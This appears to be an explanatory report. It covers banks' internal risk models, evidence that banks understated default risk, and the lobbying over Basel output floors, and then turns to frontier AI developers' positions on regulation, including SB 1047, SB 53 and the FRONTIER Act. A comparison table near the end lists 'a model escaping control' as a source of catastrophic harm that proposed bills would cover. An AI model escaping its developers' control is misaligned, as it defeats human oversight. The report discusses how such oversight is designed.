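*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) used better data, the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million, to compare estimated probabilities of default with actual defaults from 2008 to 2012. Only 45 of the 1,603 German banks in the sample adopted the IRB approach, but they made about half of the loans. These banks moved their loans to IRB in stages because supervisors had to approve each model. Meanwhile, they also estimated default probabilities for their loans still on the standardised approach, where the estimates did not affect capital requirements.

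| | IRB loans (estimate affects capital) | Standardised loans (estimate does not) |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual yearly default rate | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks' default estimates for IRB loans were too low in all five years, including the recovery, so the recession alone cannot explain the error. For standardised loans, the estimates were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards. The banks could evidently predict defaults reasonably well when their estimates did not affect their capital requirements.

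Banks' estimates of default probability were furthest off for the borrowers they considered safest. In the quarter of IRB loans with the lowest estimates, the average estimate was 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted. Chance probably explains part of this gap, because if estimates contain random errors, many of the lowest ones will be too low. But random errors would also make the highest estimates too high, and in the riskiest quarter of loans the default rate was still about 1.2 times the estimate.

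### Different estimates for the same borrower

Companies with IRB loans may have differed from the rest in ways that don't show up in the averages. Behn and colleagues therefore looked at companies that had borrowed from two of these banks, one whose estimate affected its capital and one whose didn't. Both banks were estimating the same probability, but the estimate that affected capital was 22% to 29% lower. The gap remained after accounting for some banks being generally more optimistic than others.

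There is only weak evidence that banks also gamed the rules by moving their most flattering models to the IRB approach first. Supervisors tended to approve the better models first, and these were in fact slightly better at predicting which borrowers would default. Banks also did not cut their estimates for existing borrowers when a loan moved to the IRB approach, probably because supervisors would have noticed. Risk was understated mainly in new lending. By 2010, estimates for IRB loans made in the year after the reform understated defaults by about one percentage point more than estimates for those made in the year before. Loans on the standardised approach showed no such difference. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks may have stopped recording unfavourable impressions of a borrower, such as doubts about its managers, once these raised the capital requirement.

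New loans could also turn out worse than a bank's model predicted without anyone deliberately understating risk. When several banks compete for a customer, the one whose model rates the customer too highly is most likely to make the loan. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened, but the interest rates suggest it was not the main cause. A bank that believed a company was safe would be expected to charge it less, yet interest was higher on IRB loans, even for the same company in the same year. The interest rates are the weakest part of the data, however, because the researchers had to estimate them from repayments and company accounts, and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

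Banks' estimates can also be compared on large loans in the United States, because several banks often fund one together. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, studied the estimates that 15 banks, many of them foreign, gave regulators for the same loans between 2010 and 2013. They compared each estimate with the median for that loan. One bank's default probabilities were on average 25% below the median, and another's were 69% above it. On a typical loan only two of the banks reported an estimate, so the median was often the midpoint between them, and each bank's distance from it was half the gap between the two. American agencies had blamed similar disagreements in QIS-4 partly on unfinished systems, but the disagreements persisted six years later.

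The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) compared how 32 large banks assessed the same governments, banks and companies. The 32 banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed on how risky they were. The differences could move a bank's reported capital ratio from 10% to as little as 8% or as much as 12%, although most banks fell within a narrower range.

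The Committee also examined more than 100 banks' actual portfolios and found that most of the variation in their average risk weights came from differences in their assets. A low average risk weight is therefore weak evidence of a biased model, since the bank may hold safer assets. The exercise with identical borrowers, however, measured only how far banks disagreed, so it would not have revealed a problem if they had all underestimated risk equally.

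Banks' trading models also produced different results for the same portfolios. The Basel Committee (2013) asked 15 international banks to model hypothetical trading portfolios, much as it had in 1994. Mariathasan and Merrouche report that the banks' modelling choices were an important source of the differences. In a second round later that year, the Committee found that results typically varied more for complex positions. It cautioned that hypothetical portfolios show only how much results could vary, because banks may hold quite different positions in practice.

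### Banks short of capital

If banks understated risk deliberately, the understatement should be worse at banks with little capital, which gain most from a lower capital requirement. Honest mistakes should be about as likely at strong banks as at weak ones. All four research teams tested for this difference and found that understatement was worse at banks with little capital.

Plosser and Santos found that when a bank's Tier 1 ratio was one percentage point lower, its estimated default probabilities were about 0.07 points lower for the same loans. This probably understates the link, because low estimates themselves raise the ratio. The link also appeared when the researchers compared each bank with itself over time, which suggests that it doesn't just reflect a more relaxed view of risk at banks with less capital. Nor does it seem to arise because such banks choose loans they consider unusually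 safe, since it was at least as strong for newly made loans among the lead banks that arrange them, which have less freedom to choose. The link was stronger for private companies, where outsiders know less and banks have more room for judgement.

Interest rates again suggest that some banks knew more than they reported. At banks with less capital, the reported default probabilities explained less of the interest charged, as if the banks had set prices using information they left out of their estimates. This result rests on only eight banks. Some banks in the sample were also still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet set their capital requirements. Plosser and Santos argue that these banks already had a reason to choose methods that would help them later. That is plausible, but including these banks makes the study a less direct test of the incentive to understate risk.

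In the German data too, banks with less capital reported lower default probabilities on their IRB loans than better-capitalized banks did for the same company in the same year. Banks with capital ratios above 16.7% did not understate default probabilities and, if anything, overstated them.

Begley and colleagues found that, in trading, a fall of one standard deviation in a bank's equity led to 1.17 more VaR breaches in the next quarter, compared with an average of 0.54. That is a large fall for any one bank, since the standard deviation also reflects differences between banks. Breaches are a good measure of understated risk because a bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR, which leaves the expected number of breaches unchanged. The researchers controlled for lasting differences in banks' skill and for shocks that hit every bank in the same quarter.

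These adjustments don't rule out one innocent explanation, which is that a bank badly prepared for the crisis could have lost capital and had a failing model at the same time. To test this, Begley and colleagues used the penalty for inaccurate models. A bank with up to four breaches in a year faces no penalty, while a fifth brings closer scrutiny and usually a higher multiplier on its VaR. A bank with four breaches therefore has a strong reason to avoid another, but one with five has already incurred much of the penalty. Banks just above that threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the following quarter as banks just below it.

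This test is not decisive, because breaches cluster during a crisis and a bank that has just had five may be likely to have more whatever its incentives. Their stronger evidence is that when a bank's equity was low, its reported VaR responded less to recent market swings. This suggests that the bank was using its discretion over the model to keep the figure down.

Mariathasan and Merrouche found that after regulators approved banks' internal models, risk weights fell most at weakly capitalised banks. Their first definition of "weakly capitalised" covered most of the sample, but the result held under other definitions. The fall was smaller in countries with stricter outside audits and larger where a supervisor oversaw many banks using internal models. They interpret this pattern as a sign of manipulation, though stricter audits could also catch honest mistakes.

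The studies disagree about which borrowers' risk banks understated most. Behn and colleagues found the largest gaps for safe borrowers, where a small cut in the estimate saves the most capital. Plosser and Santos found that banks with little capital understated risk more for risky borrowers, where it takes a bigger cut to save the same amount. Both teams read their result as a sign that banks were trying to save capital. Part of the difference comes from measurement, since Behn and colleagues mostly used proportional gaps and Plosser and Santos used percentage points. But because the same motive could explain either pattern, neither pattern gives much support for it. The link between low capital and understated risk is better evidence that banks were trying to save capital.

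None of this catches a banker knowingly entering a false number, and Behn and colleagues say that their paper is not about outright fraud.

### How large was the bias?

The German study's two estimates of how much banks understated risk differ widely. If actual default rates had replaced the banks' estimates, the capital requirement for the unsecured part of their IRB loans would have risen by €34.7 billion, or 76%. Correcting the gap found by comparing banks that lent to the same company would have a much smaller effect, raising the requirement for a typical loan of 100 million by 12.5% to 17.5%, from 5.2 million to between 5.9 and 6.1 million.

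The larger figure reflects every cause of the low estimates, including honest error and a deep recession. About 70% of it comes from the loans that banks rated safest, where chance errors exaggerate the gap. The smaller figure better measures the incentive's effect because it is benchmarked against estimates that did not affect capital. Behn and colleagues think the smaller figure is too low for the banks' portfolios as a whole, since errors on the safest loans reduce capital by a larger proportion. These figures suggest that linking estimates to capital cut the requirement for a typical German company loan by more than a tenth, and that the total shortfall was larger by an uncertain amount.

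The bias was much larger at some banks than others. In the American data, the default probabilities that the weakest and strongest banks reported for their shared loans differed by as much as one percentage point. Plosser and Santos calculate that this difference could change the risk-weighted assets for a typical loan by 33%. Size mattered less clearly than capital. Only large banks used the IRB approach in Germany, but among them the bigger ones understated default probabilities less, perhaps because they had easier ways to save capital. Loans on the advanced IRB approach, which gives banks more discretion, had lower risk weights and higher losses than loans on the foundation approach, though this difference was not statistically clear in the strictest tests.

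The data in all four studies end by 2013, so they cannot show whether later reforms made the models more accurate. The more recent *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, by Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, examines choices inside the models, such as how many years of past prices to use and how to simulate losses. These choices systematically changed the risk that banks reported, and banks with little equity chose less conservative methods. The rules leave such choices to the banks, so a bank can understate its risk without breaking the rules.

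## How did banks defend their models after the 2008 crisis?

After the crisis, large banks admitted that their models gave inconsistent results but argued that regulators' alternatives would be worse. They made this case most fully in 2016, when the Basel Committee proposed banning internal models for some loans and limiting how far the remaining models could lower banks' capital requirements.

### The proposal of March 2016

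In *Reducing variation in credit risk-weighted assets* (2016), the Basel Committee called the variation in banks' capital requirements excessive and said it wanted simpler rules and more comparable results. *Basel Committee Proposes Constraints on Use of Internal Model Approaches* (2016), by the law firm Debevoise, lists the main proposals: ending banks' use of models for exposures to certain large companies and financial institutions, setting minimum values for banks' estimates, and narrowing the range of methods banks could use to produce them.

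The Basel Committee doubted that banks could model borrowers that rarely default. Suppose a bank has followed 100 large companies for five years without a single default. If defaults are unrelated, there is about an 8% chance of this happening even when the true default probability is 0.5% a year. If the bank estimates the probability at 0.05% instead, the IRB formula requires 1.6 million of capital for a loan of 100 million, rather than the 5.6 million required at 0.5%.

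The Committee was also considering an output floor, which limits how far a bank's models can reduce its total risk-weighted assets. The bank calculates this total twice, once with its models and once with the standardised approach, and its final figure may not fall below a set percentage of the standardised one. The Committee considered floors of 60% to 90% in 2016 and settled on 72.5% in December 2017.

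For example, a bank's models might give 50 billion of risk-weighted assets while the standardised approach gives 100 billion. The floor raises the bank's figure to 72.5 billion, so its capital requirement at 8% rises from 4 billion to 5.8 billion. If the bank then makes its estimates more optimistic, so that its models give 45 billion, its requirement stays at 5.8 billion. But a bank whose models give 90 billion is above the floor and can still reduce its requirement by making its estimates more optimistic.

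### Would a floor encourage risky lending?

The Institute of International Finance (2016), the association that had led the lobbying on Basel II, replied in June with an 83-page letter (American Banker, *Banks Tell Basel to Back Off Credit-Risk Capital Restrictions*). The IIF accepted that the variation was a problem, and a task force of 43 banks had already drawn up 78 recommendations for making their models more alike. It objected mainly to the replacement, the standardised approach, in which "all assets are herded into only three or four risk buckets". The IIF said these buckets overstate the risk of the best borrowers and understate that of the weakest.

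The complaint is easiest to see for a bank already at the output floor, where each new loan raises the capital requirement according to the loan's standardised weight, regardless of the bank's model. The table shows the capital required for an extra loan of 100 million to a company with no outside rating and a standardised weight of 100%.

| Company's probability of default | Under the bank's model | At the output floor |
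|---|---|---|
| 0.10% | 2.4 million | 5.8 million |
| 0.25% | 4.0 million | 5.8 million |
| 1.00% | 7.4 million | 5.8 million |
| 5.00% | 12.0 million | 5.8 million |

A bank at the floor needs the same capital for a very safe company as for one fifty times as likely to default. It can charge the second company more interest, so risky lending earns shareholders a higher return until borrowers default. Trade associations warned that the plan would therefore push banks towards less creditworthy borrowers, according to *Banks to ramp up credit risk if Basel scraps internal models*, a Risk.net report. The IIF expected "barbelled" balance sheets, with risky loans at one end and, at the other, very safe assets that banks hold partly to meet liquidity rules. Creditworthy companies would borrow from less regulated lenders instead.

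The IIF said that some banks had tried using their own models to choose borrowers and set interest rates even though regulators ignored the results, but that this did not last. According to the IIF, these banks had to subsidise their safe loans with profits from risky ones. The cheap safe loans then grew faster than the rest of the portfolio, until there were too few risky loans to pay for them.

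This is the banks' strongest argument, and supervisors had made much the same criticism of Basel I. But the Committee had found in its own 1999 review that the evidence that Basel I led banks to swap safe loans for risky ones was thin. For loans that banks could still model, the problem would arise only at banks bound by the floor, so its extent would depend on how high regulators set the floor. The Committee planned to move loans to other banks and to the largest companies to the standardised approach outright, so for those loans the problem would arise at every bank that had used models. The argument also depends on the models identifying safe borrowers reliably. In the German data, banks' estimates were furthest below actual default rates for the borrowers they rated safest, the group that the IIF most wanted to protect from blunt rules.

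### Were the models good enough to keep?

The IIF published charts as evidence that the models had worked. The data came from Global Credit Data, an organisation through which banks pool their loan records. The charts compared predicted and actual defaults among large companies from 2003 to 2013. Actual defaults stayed below the predictions even at the height of the crisis, which the IIF attributed to the layers of caution that banks build into their estimates.

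The German study found the opposite, with defaults on IRB loans exceeding the banks' estimates in all five years from 2008 to 2012. Both results could be correct, because the German data included many smaller companies and covered a single country. But the German study had a better comparison, since it could compare estimates that affected capital with estimates that did not. An average across many banks can also hide understatement at the banks that matter most. Researchers found that understatement was worse at banks short of capital, and cautious estimates at strong banks could cancel it out in the average.

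The two sides also disagreed about how well risk-weighted ratios predict bank failures. Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England had argued in 2012 that they did no better than a simple leverage ratio. The IIF replied that his data ended in 2006, when the ratios still used Basel I's weights, and that the rating agency Moody's had more recently found a risk-weighted ratio to be the best predictor. The objection to Haldane's data is fair, but the Moody's result shows only that the ratio helps tell weak banks from strong ones. If every bank understated its risk by a fifth, their ranking would be unchanged, but they would all have too little capital.

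The IIF blamed the crisis partly on the "blunt" rules of Basel I, which had applied to loans before the crisis. Its explanation leaves out trading, where banks' own VaR models had set capital requirements for a decade and then failed badly.

The IIF argued that, for borrowers that rarely default, a lack of defaults is itself a sign of low risk. It is some evidence, but a short record without defaults is consistent with a wide range of default probabilities, as the example of the 100 companies shows. The IIF's suggestion that banks pool their data was more useful. With ten times as many companies, a record without defaults would almost rule out a default probability of 0.5%, if defaults were unrelated. Pooling helps less for the very largest companies, because many banks lend to the same ones.

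The IIF also drew on the Committee's own 2013 study, which had found that real differences between banks' assets explained about three quarters of the variation in risk weights. But the study could not show whether banks as a group were too optimistic.

The IIF also argued that large banks would no doubt go on modelling risk whatever the rules, but that the case for spending on models was "much more compelling" if they counted towards capital. This fits awkwardly with the claim that the models are essential to running a bank well. German banks did keep estimating default probabilities for loans on the standardised approach, but they were preparing to move many of those loans to IRB and may not have bothered otherwise. Those estimates were more accurate than the ones for loans already on IRB.

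### The cost to borrowers

The IIF warned that the proposals could make credit scarcer and more expensive, and that they came on top of large increases since the crisis. It pointed out that many businesses still depended on banks for funding.

Going by the table above, the floor raises the capital for a 100 million loan to the company with a 0.25% default probability by 1.8 million. If shareholders expect to earn 8 percentage points a year more than the bank's lenders do, the extra capital costs the bank roughly 144,000 a year before tax. If the bank passed all of this on, the company's interest rate would rise by about 0.14 percentage points. The true figure may be lower, because a safer bank should be able to raise money more cheaply. In return, the public is less likely to have to rescue the bank.

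The increase would be larger for the safest borrowers, who can most easily borrow elsewhere. American regulators later accepted part of this argument. Federal Reserve staff (Aiken, Barger and colleagues, 2026) wrote in a memo, *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal*, that excessive requirements for traditional business such as mortgages may have sped up its move to nonbank lenders.

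### The bargain of December 2017

Other associations backed the IIF within weeks. GFMA (2016), which represents large financial firms worldwide, responded jointly with the derivatives dealers' association ISDA and two other groups. Their letter called the plan "the most significant conceptual change to the capital framework" in years, nearly the same phrase the IIF had used. The Clearing House (2016), an association of large American banks, sent its own letter two days later. The IIF was also running its own impact study alongside the Committee's, much as it had tested credit models with ISDA in 2000.

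The banks also appealed to a promise by the central-bank governors and heads of supervision who oversee the Committee. These officials had committed not to raise capital requirements significantly, and the IIF argued that the proposals would break this commitment. In 1999 the Committee had promised at least to maintain overall capital. By 2016, after Basel III had already raised requirements, the promise protected banks against a further significant increase.

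The table compares the Committee's proposals and the IIF's requests with the December 2017 agreement, which the Committee outlined in its *High-level summary of Basel III reforms*.

| | March 2016 proposal | IIF's request | December 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans to banks | Standardised approach | Models assign each loan to one of many fixed weights | Foundation IRB |
| Companies in groups with over €50 billion of assets | Standardised approach | Foundation IRB where default data are too thin | Foundation IRB |
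| Annual revenue above which a company loses advanced IRB | €200 million | A higher threshold | €500 million |
| Minimum loss given default on mortgages | 10% | 5% if insured, otherwise 10% | 5% |
| Weight for holdings of shares | 250% | 150% to 200% | 250% for most |
| Output floor | 60% to 90% under consideration | Opposed | 72.5% |

The Committee chose foundation IRB for many borrowers it had meant to move to the standardised approach. Banks could still estimate these borrowers' probability of default, but not their loss given default, on which banks' estimates differed most. The IIF had suggested foundation IRB for some financial borrowers. On mortgages, banks got more than the IIF had asked for. The Committee also dropped the scaling factor of 1.06, and this change alone cut risk-weighted assets on IRB loans by almost 6%.

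The Committee might have made these changes without the lobbying, since foundation IRB is a sensible compromise. The banks also lost on the most important item, the output floor, although the floor was set at 72.5%, slightly below the middle of the range.

Disagreement over the floor delayed the agreement for a year past the Committee's original deadline. American negotiators wanted a high floor, and the German and French authorities resisted. European banks had more to lose because they relied more on models and kept more low-risk mortgages on their books. American banks already had to meet the standardised requirement in full, so a floor below 100% of it would have little effect on them.

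Andreas Dombret, who was responsible for banking supervision on the board of Germany's central bank, called floors "a reasonable approach" in 2015 but opposed one in 2016. His change of mind fits the pattern in the leaked positions, where regulators tended to defend their country's largest bank. But by 2016 the Committee had proposed percentages for the floor and planned to restrict the models as well. A regulator could accept a floor in principle but think this combination too severe, or could learn from an impact study how hard it would hit his country's banks.

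### How Europe and Britain applied the floor

Banks then had a second chance to seek relief when countries wrote the agreement into law. The Committee had allowed five years to raise the floor from 50% to 72.5%, and in 2020 it delayed the schedule by a year because of the pandemic.

The European Union started later still. Under a 2024 law, its floor began at 50% in 2025 and reaches 72.5% in 2030. Until the end of 2032, banks calculating the standardised figure on which the floor is based can count a loan to an unrated company at 65% instead of 100% if the company's default probability is no higher than 0.5%. With the floor at 72.5%, this lowers the capital it requires for a loan of 100 million from 5.8 million to about 3.8 million. Member states may also allow a lower weight for some low-risk mortgages over the same period.

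The relief for unrated companies weakens the floor in another way, because the bank itself estimates whether a company meets the 0.5% limit. The floor is meant to limit the effect of banks' own estimates, but for these loans an optimistic estimate lowers the floor too. The relief has a reasonable purpose, since few European companies have an outside rating and many of those without one are sound. Regulators could have achieved that purpose with a test based on published accounts.

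In January 2025, Britain's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, postponed the start of its version by a year, to 1 January 2027, so that it could first see what the United States would do. It kept 2030 as the year in which the floor reaches 72.5%. Regulators don't want their banks to face stricter rules than foreign rivals, so when banks win a delay in one large market, banks elsewhere are more likely to get one too.

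### The United States drops models for loans

In July 2023 the Federal Reserve and two other American regulators proposed going further than the Basel agreement by ending the use of internal models for credit risk and operational risk. They estimated that their plan would raise large banks' capital requirements by about 16%.

Large banks lobbied hard against the 2023 plan, as the Chinese newspaper *Securities Times* (2026) reported. Their trade associations also ran television advertisements, some during football games, warning that families and small businesses would pay more for credit. In September 2024 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, Michael Barr, outlined a revision that would have roughly halved the increase in capital requirements for the largest banks. The agencies never issued that revision, and in March 2026 they replaced the 2023 plan with a new one.

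The new proposal also removes internal models for credit and operational risk. Aiken and colleagues reasoned that a single standardised method would be simpler and more consistent, and that the Federal Reserve's yearly stress tests would keep requirements sensitive to risk. Banks could still use models for trading, where the proposal gives more credit for diversification than the Basel standard does. Banks had sought this concession in the 1990s.

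The table shows the staff's estimates for the largest and most international American banks. The estimates refer to common equity tier 1, the core of Tier 1 capital.

| Change | Effect on capital requirement |
|---|---|
| New Basel III rules | +1.4% |
| Lower surcharge for the banks whose failure would do most damage | −3.8% |
| Stress tests: trading and operational losses | −4.3% |
| Stress tests: other changes | +1.9% |
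| Total | −4.8% |

The new Basel rules alone would raise the requirement slightly, because higher capital for trading outweighs lower capital for lending. The overall fall comes from changes to the surcharge and the stress tests. Part of the stress-test change removes an overlap, since the new rules would cover some of the same losses. The Federal Reserve had already loosened a leverage ratio for the largest banks in November 2025.

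Aiken and colleagues give some good reasons for the relief. Large American banks had more than doubled their capital since the crisis, adding over $1 trillion. The surcharge had also risen gradually, partly because its formula used fixed numbers while the economy grew. Smaller banks would do better than the largest ones, and those with less than $100 billion of assets would see a fall of 7.8%. The opening statement in the Federal Reserve's *Open Board Meeting Transcript* (2026), from the meeting that approved the proposals for comment, said that parts of the post-crisis rules "may warrant recalibration".

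The final rule had not appeared by 6 December 2026. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected the board to complete it that month (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*). The board had scheduled its vote for 10 December, according to *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed 2026), an investment newsletter.

The 2023 and 2026 plans both take credit risk models away from banks, but the 2023 plan would have raised large banks' capital requirements by about 16%, while the 2026 plan would lower them. The plans differ in calibration, meaning the numbers regulators chose for their own formulas. Banks can therefore win lower requirements without any power to assess themselves. It is uncertain how much of this relief is due to lobbying, because the change of president in 2025 also brought in regulators who favoured lighter rules.

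American banks also had less to lose by giving up the models than European banks would. They had to meet the standardised requirement in full, so a model that produced a lower figure gained them little. In 2016 the IIF had objected to the Committee's proposal to let countries comply with the Basel standards without allowing any internal models, because the IIF thought no country should be able to opt out.

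Standardised rules have one advantage for the public, because regulators have to publish any cut to a risk weight and invite comments, whereas a bank can make its estimates more optimistic in ways that outsiders may not notice for years. But banks will still have opportunities for influence. Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 in September 2026 to seek comments every year on the models and scenarios in its stress tests. Large banks will be well placed to use that opportunity because they have the most at stake and the most modelling experts.

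## What rules do frontier AI developers ask for?

The main American developers of frontier AI have asked governments for different things, and several have changed their positions since 2023. Some have opposed any new duty. Most now accept a duty to publish safety documents, and in 2026 the two leading companies began asking for outside testing and for limits on how fast AI advances. Nearly all the developers have preferred one national law to a separate law in each state.

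### The fight over SB 1047

OpenAI and Microsoft at first asked for rules requiring prior government approval. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models, and Microsoft published a similar proposal that month. But in May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

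State senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. Early versions would have let the state penalise a developer before its model had done any harm.

OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener, arguing that the federal government should handle such risks and that the bill would drive engineers out of California. Google opposed it too. Meta, which lets anyone download many of its models, objected that developers would be liable for what other people did with them. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said that California should probably pass it.

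In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators changed it. It asked them to drop a planned state agency and most penalties that applied before any harm. Under its proposal, companies would write their own safety plans and be liable if a catastrophe happened and their plan had fallen short. Legislators made many of these changes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

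Anthropic was friendlier to SB 1047 than OpenAI, Google or Meta, but its requests also removed much of the state's power to judge a safety plan in advance. It argued that nobody yet knew enough to write detailed rules, which was fair in 2024. But liability after harm occurs is a weak deterrent when the damage could exceed everything the company owns.

### Publishing safety frameworks

In 2025 Congress considered barring states from passing AI laws for ten years. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were urging the Senate to agree. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, opposed the ban and called for a national transparency standard. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that he noted Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published safety frameworks, though no federal law required them to. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove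 the ban.

Anthropic published its own version of such a standard in July 2025. It would require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a summary of their tests, and would make it illegal to lie about following the framework. Each developer would still decide most of what its framework contained. In September Anthropic endorsed SB 53, Wiener's second attempt, which rested on the same idea and became law that month. Anthropic already did most of what it was asking for, so it had little to change. A legal duty is still useful because it prevents a company under commercial pressure from quietly dropping the practice.

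In August 2025, OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with California's rules if it had signed either the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The European code was a serious alternative because it goes into more detail than California's SB 53, but the federal agreements were a much weaker one because they were voluntary. California granted a small part of the request by giving itself the option to accept a federal standard for reporting incidents.

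The companies split differently over the European code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it in the summer of 2025, though Google warned that European rules could slow AI development. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and called other parts harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the law it was meant to explain.

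New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it and repeated that they wanted a federal law. They disagreed more sharply in Illinois. Wired reported in April 2026 that OpenAI backed a bill there, SB 3444, that would have shielded a developer from liability for mass deaths or billion-dollar losses if it had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed it. Giving developers legal protection in return for publishing would have favoured them much more than simply requiring them to publish. SB 3444 was separate from SB 315, the audit law Illinois passed in July.

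### Asking for outside testing

In June 2026 both companies published proposals for federal law. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, judged that OpenAI had specified preemption, the overriding of state laws, "far more fully" than the risk measures, the thresholds or the assessing bodies. If Congress passed such a plan unchanged, the states would lose their powers before a working federal system existed.

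Anthropic's proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, came out eight days after OpenAI's. In an accompanying essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that transparency laws and similar steps were "not enough", but that until recently they had seemed like all that was possible. He now wanted compulsory testing and auditing of frontier models, like that required for cars, aircraft and drugs. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes him as writing that a model's release "should be blocked or reversed" if the model did not meet high safety standards.

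On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. A company spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in the June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had already introduced another bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It grew out of a broader draft that would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed that draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

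Both bills are framework-based and would require developers to report serious incidents and let independent evaluators examine their work. Neither requires prior approval, so a developer could release a model unless the government intervened. The table compares the main clauses. It is based on Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) and Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) for Anthropic's draft, and on the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) for the FRONTIER Act.

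| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate | Anyone who registers with the Commerce Department | Organisations that the Commerce Department licenses |
| Who hires the evaluator | Developer may pay, if the fee does not depend on the result | Developer hires a licensed evaluator |
| Harm that counts | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | The same |
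| Sources of harm | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, a model escaping control | Also chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and acts that would be crimes such as murder or theft if a person committed them |
| Who can block a model | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Length of a block | Set by the court | 45 days at first, then 90 days at a time |
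| Who sets detailed standards | Nobody without a new law | Commerce Department, with yearly review |
| State laws overridden | Public disclosure, outside evaluation, incident reporting; also state orders to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Public disclosure, outside evaluation, incident reporting |

### Who checks the evaluators?

An evaluator paid by the developer it evaluates may lose the next contract if it keeps finding faults, even if its fee doesn't depend on the result. Hashim reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, wrote on X that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price.

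The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has this problem too, since the developer also chooses the evaluator. But licensing gives the evaluator a reason to be strict, because being lenient to keep one client could lose it the right to serve any of them. To get a licence, an evaluator must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for review. It loses the licence if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make.

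The licensed evaluators would examine only "very large" developers, which have had revenues of more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. They would do so at least every six months, according to PRIA's *FRONTIER Act*. A developer with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending would need only a yearly audit of whether it had followed its own framework. A company could pass that audit by following a weak framework, although Commerce would set minimum requirements for what frameworks contain.

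The bill's test of adequate safety is loose. Evaluators must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model is expected to produce benefits worth $100 billion and might cause a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of damage, then on a simple calculation it passes as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 10%. Developers would also have a strong incentive to supply high estimates of the benefits.

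The FRONTIER Act provides little legal basis for the office that would run all this. According to a LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the bill establishes the Under Secretary for AI Security in a single line of its definitions. The Secretary of Commerce would choose this official, who would write the rules and license the evaluators. The advocacy group ARI also gives the bill a mixed verdict in the title of its 2026 statement, *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

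### How hard should it be to block a model?

If an evaluator concludes that a model already on sale could help a terrorist make a biological weapon, both bills require the evaluator to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. After that, the bills work quite differently.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can suspend a model on a preliminary finding. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip both if the danger is too close to wait. The suspension lapses after 45 days unless the Secretary makes a full written finding. The developer can demand a fast hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the suspension, and can then go to court.

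Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department must go to court before it can block a model. It must make a detailed case separate from the evaluator's, and the judge decides "without deference" to either. The judge must also consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

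Calvin's objection is strong. A statute that lists the harms of acting but omits the harms of waiting encourages a judge to give more weight to the first. The judge could still consider the harms of waiting, and proof of an imminent risk to more than 50 lives would presumably count for a lot. Calvin also argued that the draft probably made a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law, because it barred state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

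The draft also falls short of what Amodei asked for in June, which was to block the release of any model that did not meet high standards. Under the draft, a model could fail every standard an evaluator applied and still stay on sale unless the Commerce Department could prove an imminent catastrophe.

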